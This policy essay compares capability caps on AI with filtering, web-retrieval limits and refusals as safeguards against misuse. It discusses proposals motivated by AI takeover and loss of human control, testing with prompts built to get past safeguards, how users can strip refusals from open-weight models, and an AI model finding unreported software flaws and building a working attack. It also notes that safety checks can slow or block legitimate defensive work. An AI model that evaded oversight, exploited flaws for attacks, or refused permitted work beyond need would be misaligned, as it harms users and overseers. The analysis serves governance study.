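News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI wants to define these limits by performance. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

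Perplexity is a poor metric for a cap against misuse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Memorising more text, however, does improve it. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how well they work out why an experiment failed.

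### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Several laws contain compute thresholds, but in most of them the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. It doesn't cap model size for developers that meet those duties.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (statute published by Counsel Stack). Developers' main duties include publishing transparency reports and a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). New York uses the same threshold but exempts universities engaged in academic research (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois also adopted the threshold, in a law that takes effect in January 2027, with reporting and audit duties starting a year later (American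 Legal Blogger compares the three laws).

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

An American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would turn the same figure into an actual cap. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The bill did not leave committee in 2026. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders, one of the bill's sponsors, intends to revive it in January. As of early December, Congress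 had not passed any comprehensive AI law, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

| Rule or proposal | Operations | Consequence above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause until safety rules exist | Bill |
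| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment and incident reports | Law |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework and reports | Law |

California's legislature accepted that its threshold might miss some dangerous models. It wrote in the act's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, this could happen early, because a fairly modest model can retrieve them.

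### Most proposals aim at loss of control

Scher and colleagues write that their proposed halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", meaning AI systems that pursue unintended goals and take power from people. They mention misuse among several other risks a halt would reduce. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard limits on computation because he expects AI more capable than people in general to be uncontrollable.

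Altman and Brockman also base their argument on human control. They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, but they say shared standards should restrict misuse too. On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing the use of AI to build better AI, possibly by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for that purpose. He rejects a full pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

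The motive for a limit affects where it would fall. A model might have to be far more capable to escape human control than to tell a novice why a laboratory step failed. A limit meant to prevent escape could therefore permit models that give novices plenty of help with misuse.

One argument for training caps does apply to misuse. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, authorities have to monitor how they are used, for example to detect work on biological weapons. They would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run such a model. The paper concludes that never training the models would cost far less. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor their use centrally.

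### The case for ranking caps low

A cap weakens a model for everyone, including programmers, translators and people checking a contract, whereas a refusal policy for biology mostly affects biologists. Many users wouldn't notice the cap, since easy requests need little reasoning. It would hinder work on hard problems, including drug research and finding faults in software before attackers do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities.

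A capped model can also still recite a procedure. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, provides a rough test. Training it took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by a standard rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token. That is around one-fortieth of the strictest proposed cap, yet the model had learned enough proxy biology to score well above chance. A developer could train a model of the same size on more than 40 times as much text and stay under the cap.

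Those tests covered single facts, and a small model may garble a long procedure or miss an obscure one that a larger model would have memorised. A training cap therefore reduces stored knowledge to some extent, but a procedure that appears in hundreds of documents is among the last things a smaller model would lose.

A training cap also does not affect models that already exist. The table in the simple model of uplift is based on a perfect cap, which removes all of AI's help with adapting a procedure. Real proposals would only stop that help from growing. In case B, where users mostly need help adapting, AI raises the chance of success at that stage from 0.1 to 0.4. If the next generation of models would raise it to 0.6, uplift would grow from 0.03 to 0.049. A training cap might prevent that increase, but the existing uplift of 0.03 would remain.

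Even a freeze would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computation past improvements had needed and found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on AI research, which would burden scientists as well as companies.

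Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. Running at half speed, those 100 chips would need about eight months to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues propose to prevent this by requiring any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that international proposals depend on technical checks, such as metering built into chips, that are not yet good enough. A single hidden training run could undo much of the protection if someone published the resulting model.

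Per-task caps are easier to introduce because a company can change a setting on its own servers. They are also easy to get around if a user can split one hard problem across several conversations, and users of open-weight models can choose the setting themselves.

### Adapting and troubleshooting are reasoning

The main objection to ranking caps on general reasoning low is that a user who already has a procedure needs the model's reasoning ability to work out what went wrong, like a baker who followed a recipe and got a dense loaf.

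The evidence that more reasoning improves help with troubleshooting is suggestive. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss did much better on hard science questions at high reasoning effort than at low, but taking the most common of many answers didn't improve its troubleshooting. So not every form of extra computation helps, and a per-task cap could miss whatever makes a model good at finding faults. Part of that may be having read about many similar cases. For example, a model that has read about a thousand dense loaves of bread may recognise the problem without much reasoning.

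The objection counts more against filters and web limits than against refusals, which can also cover troubleshooting. A company can also weaken its model only in specific fields, as Anthropic does in biology and chemistry, without making it worse at contracts or code.

### Deriving what a filter removed

Another objection is that a model with strong reasoning could work out removed knowledge from what remains. Shumailov and colleagues raise this possibility and ask for a way to "explicitly limit the reasoning capability" of models, regardless of the prompt.

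In context, that phrase describes a limit on content, though on its own it sounds like a call for a reasoning cap. It comes from a passage about a model that should not reason about tigers but should still reason about zebras. The paper's conclusion accordingly emphasizes content filtering.

Reasoning alone can't supply measured details such as a proving time, but a baker can prove four small loaves for different times and compare them. A strong model could plan such trials and interpret the results, so reasoning can replace a missing figure if the user can experiment. Novices would struggle to do this reliably, and in a dangerous field each trial uses up materials and may attract attention. This is therefore mainly a concern with skilled users, who are also the most likely to have found the original figure already.

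### Searching well takes reasoning

Tool-using agents can look up what a filter removed. This is an objection to filtering, but it may also strengthen the case for capping general reasoning ability, because searching well is a general skill.

Suppose a user wants the recipe for a regional bread known by a dialect name. One recipe is in a scanned cookbook under a different spelling. A forum post says the cookbook's oven temperature is wrong, and a student's thesis gives the right one without naming the bread. To put these together, an agent has to guess that the spelling varies, notice that two sources disagree, and recognise that the thesis describes the same bread. Making the agent worse at reasoning in general would probably make it worse at each step.

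Agents help most when a procedure is scattered or obscure, but finding such a procedure also takes the most reasoning, which creates a difficulty for the retrieval view. Procedures the model has memorised are an exception, because it can recite them without searching.

The simple model shows how a filter and a cap could depend on each other. Suppose that in case A, where AI helps only with finding the procedure, an agent makes up completely for filtering by searching harder, and that a cap halves its chance of finding the procedure on the web. All of these figures are invented:

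| Safeguard | Stored knowledge (w) | Web retrieval (r) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Filter alone | 0 | 0.75 | 0.030 |
| Cap alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Filter and cap | 0 | 0.375 | 0.015 |

The filter alone removes none of the uplift and the cap alone removes only a sixth, but together they remove half, because the filter forces the agent to search and the cap makes it search badly.

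The provider of a hosted model could limit web retrieval instead of capping the model's reasoning. For an open-weight model, weaker reasoning would be the only limit on searching that stays with the model after release, and it would not help much if a stronger open-weight model were available.

It is uncertain how much search depends on reasoning, since only the smaller of the two gpt-oss models gained more from tools at high reasoning effort. Search engines with built-in AI may also do some of the reasoning for a capped agent, which could send a vague question and get back an answer that another company's model had already pieced together.

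### When there is no procedure to withhold

Knowledge filters and web limits do little when the user wants something nobody has written down. An undiscovered software flaw is the clearest example, because there is no document describing it for a filter to remove or a search to find.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already do more than retrieve known attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it examine a well-defended web browser, and it found more unknown flaws and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had.

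When OpenAI released Astra for general use in September 2026, it restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers instead of capping the model's reasoning. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would have full access at first. The limit depends on the subject of the work, so someone using Astra for mathematics still gets the model's full ability.

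A subject limit can work here because a filter on requests and answers only has to detect that someone is asking for an attack on software, whether or not the flaw is already known. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The objection about undiscovered flaws therefore holds against knowledge filtering and web limits, but not against refusals.

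The restriction still affects other users. OpenAI warns that its extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and some work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Much of the burden falls on defenders, because looking for a flaw to repair resembles looking for one to exploit. A general cap would burden defenders in the same way, and a company could not lift it for those it has vetted.

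If someone released an open-weight model with Astra's abilities, users could strip out its refusals, and filtering would remove few of the skills it uses to find new flaws. The main protection left would be not to train or release such a model. A cap ranks above the other safeguards for undiscovered flaws and open-weight models.

### Where the low ranking holds

The case for ranking a cap on reasoning ability low is strongest for novices who use a hosted model to follow a well-documented technique. Cell culture in the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues is a harmless example of such a technique, and a much weaker model could probably have supplied the instructions too. When the technique is dangerous, a refusal withholds instructions that a capped model would still give.

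A cap on general reasoning may do more against specialists than filters or web limits, since specialists need little help finding procedures. On a hosted model, it still ranks below a well-enforced restriction on the dangerous subject, which can cover troubleshooting and limits other users less. That ranking depends on the developer recognising the subject even when a specialist describes a failed step in neutral terms, whereas a cap would weaken the answer whether or not the developer recognised the subject.

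Withholding a strong model from everyone provides mostly temporary protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
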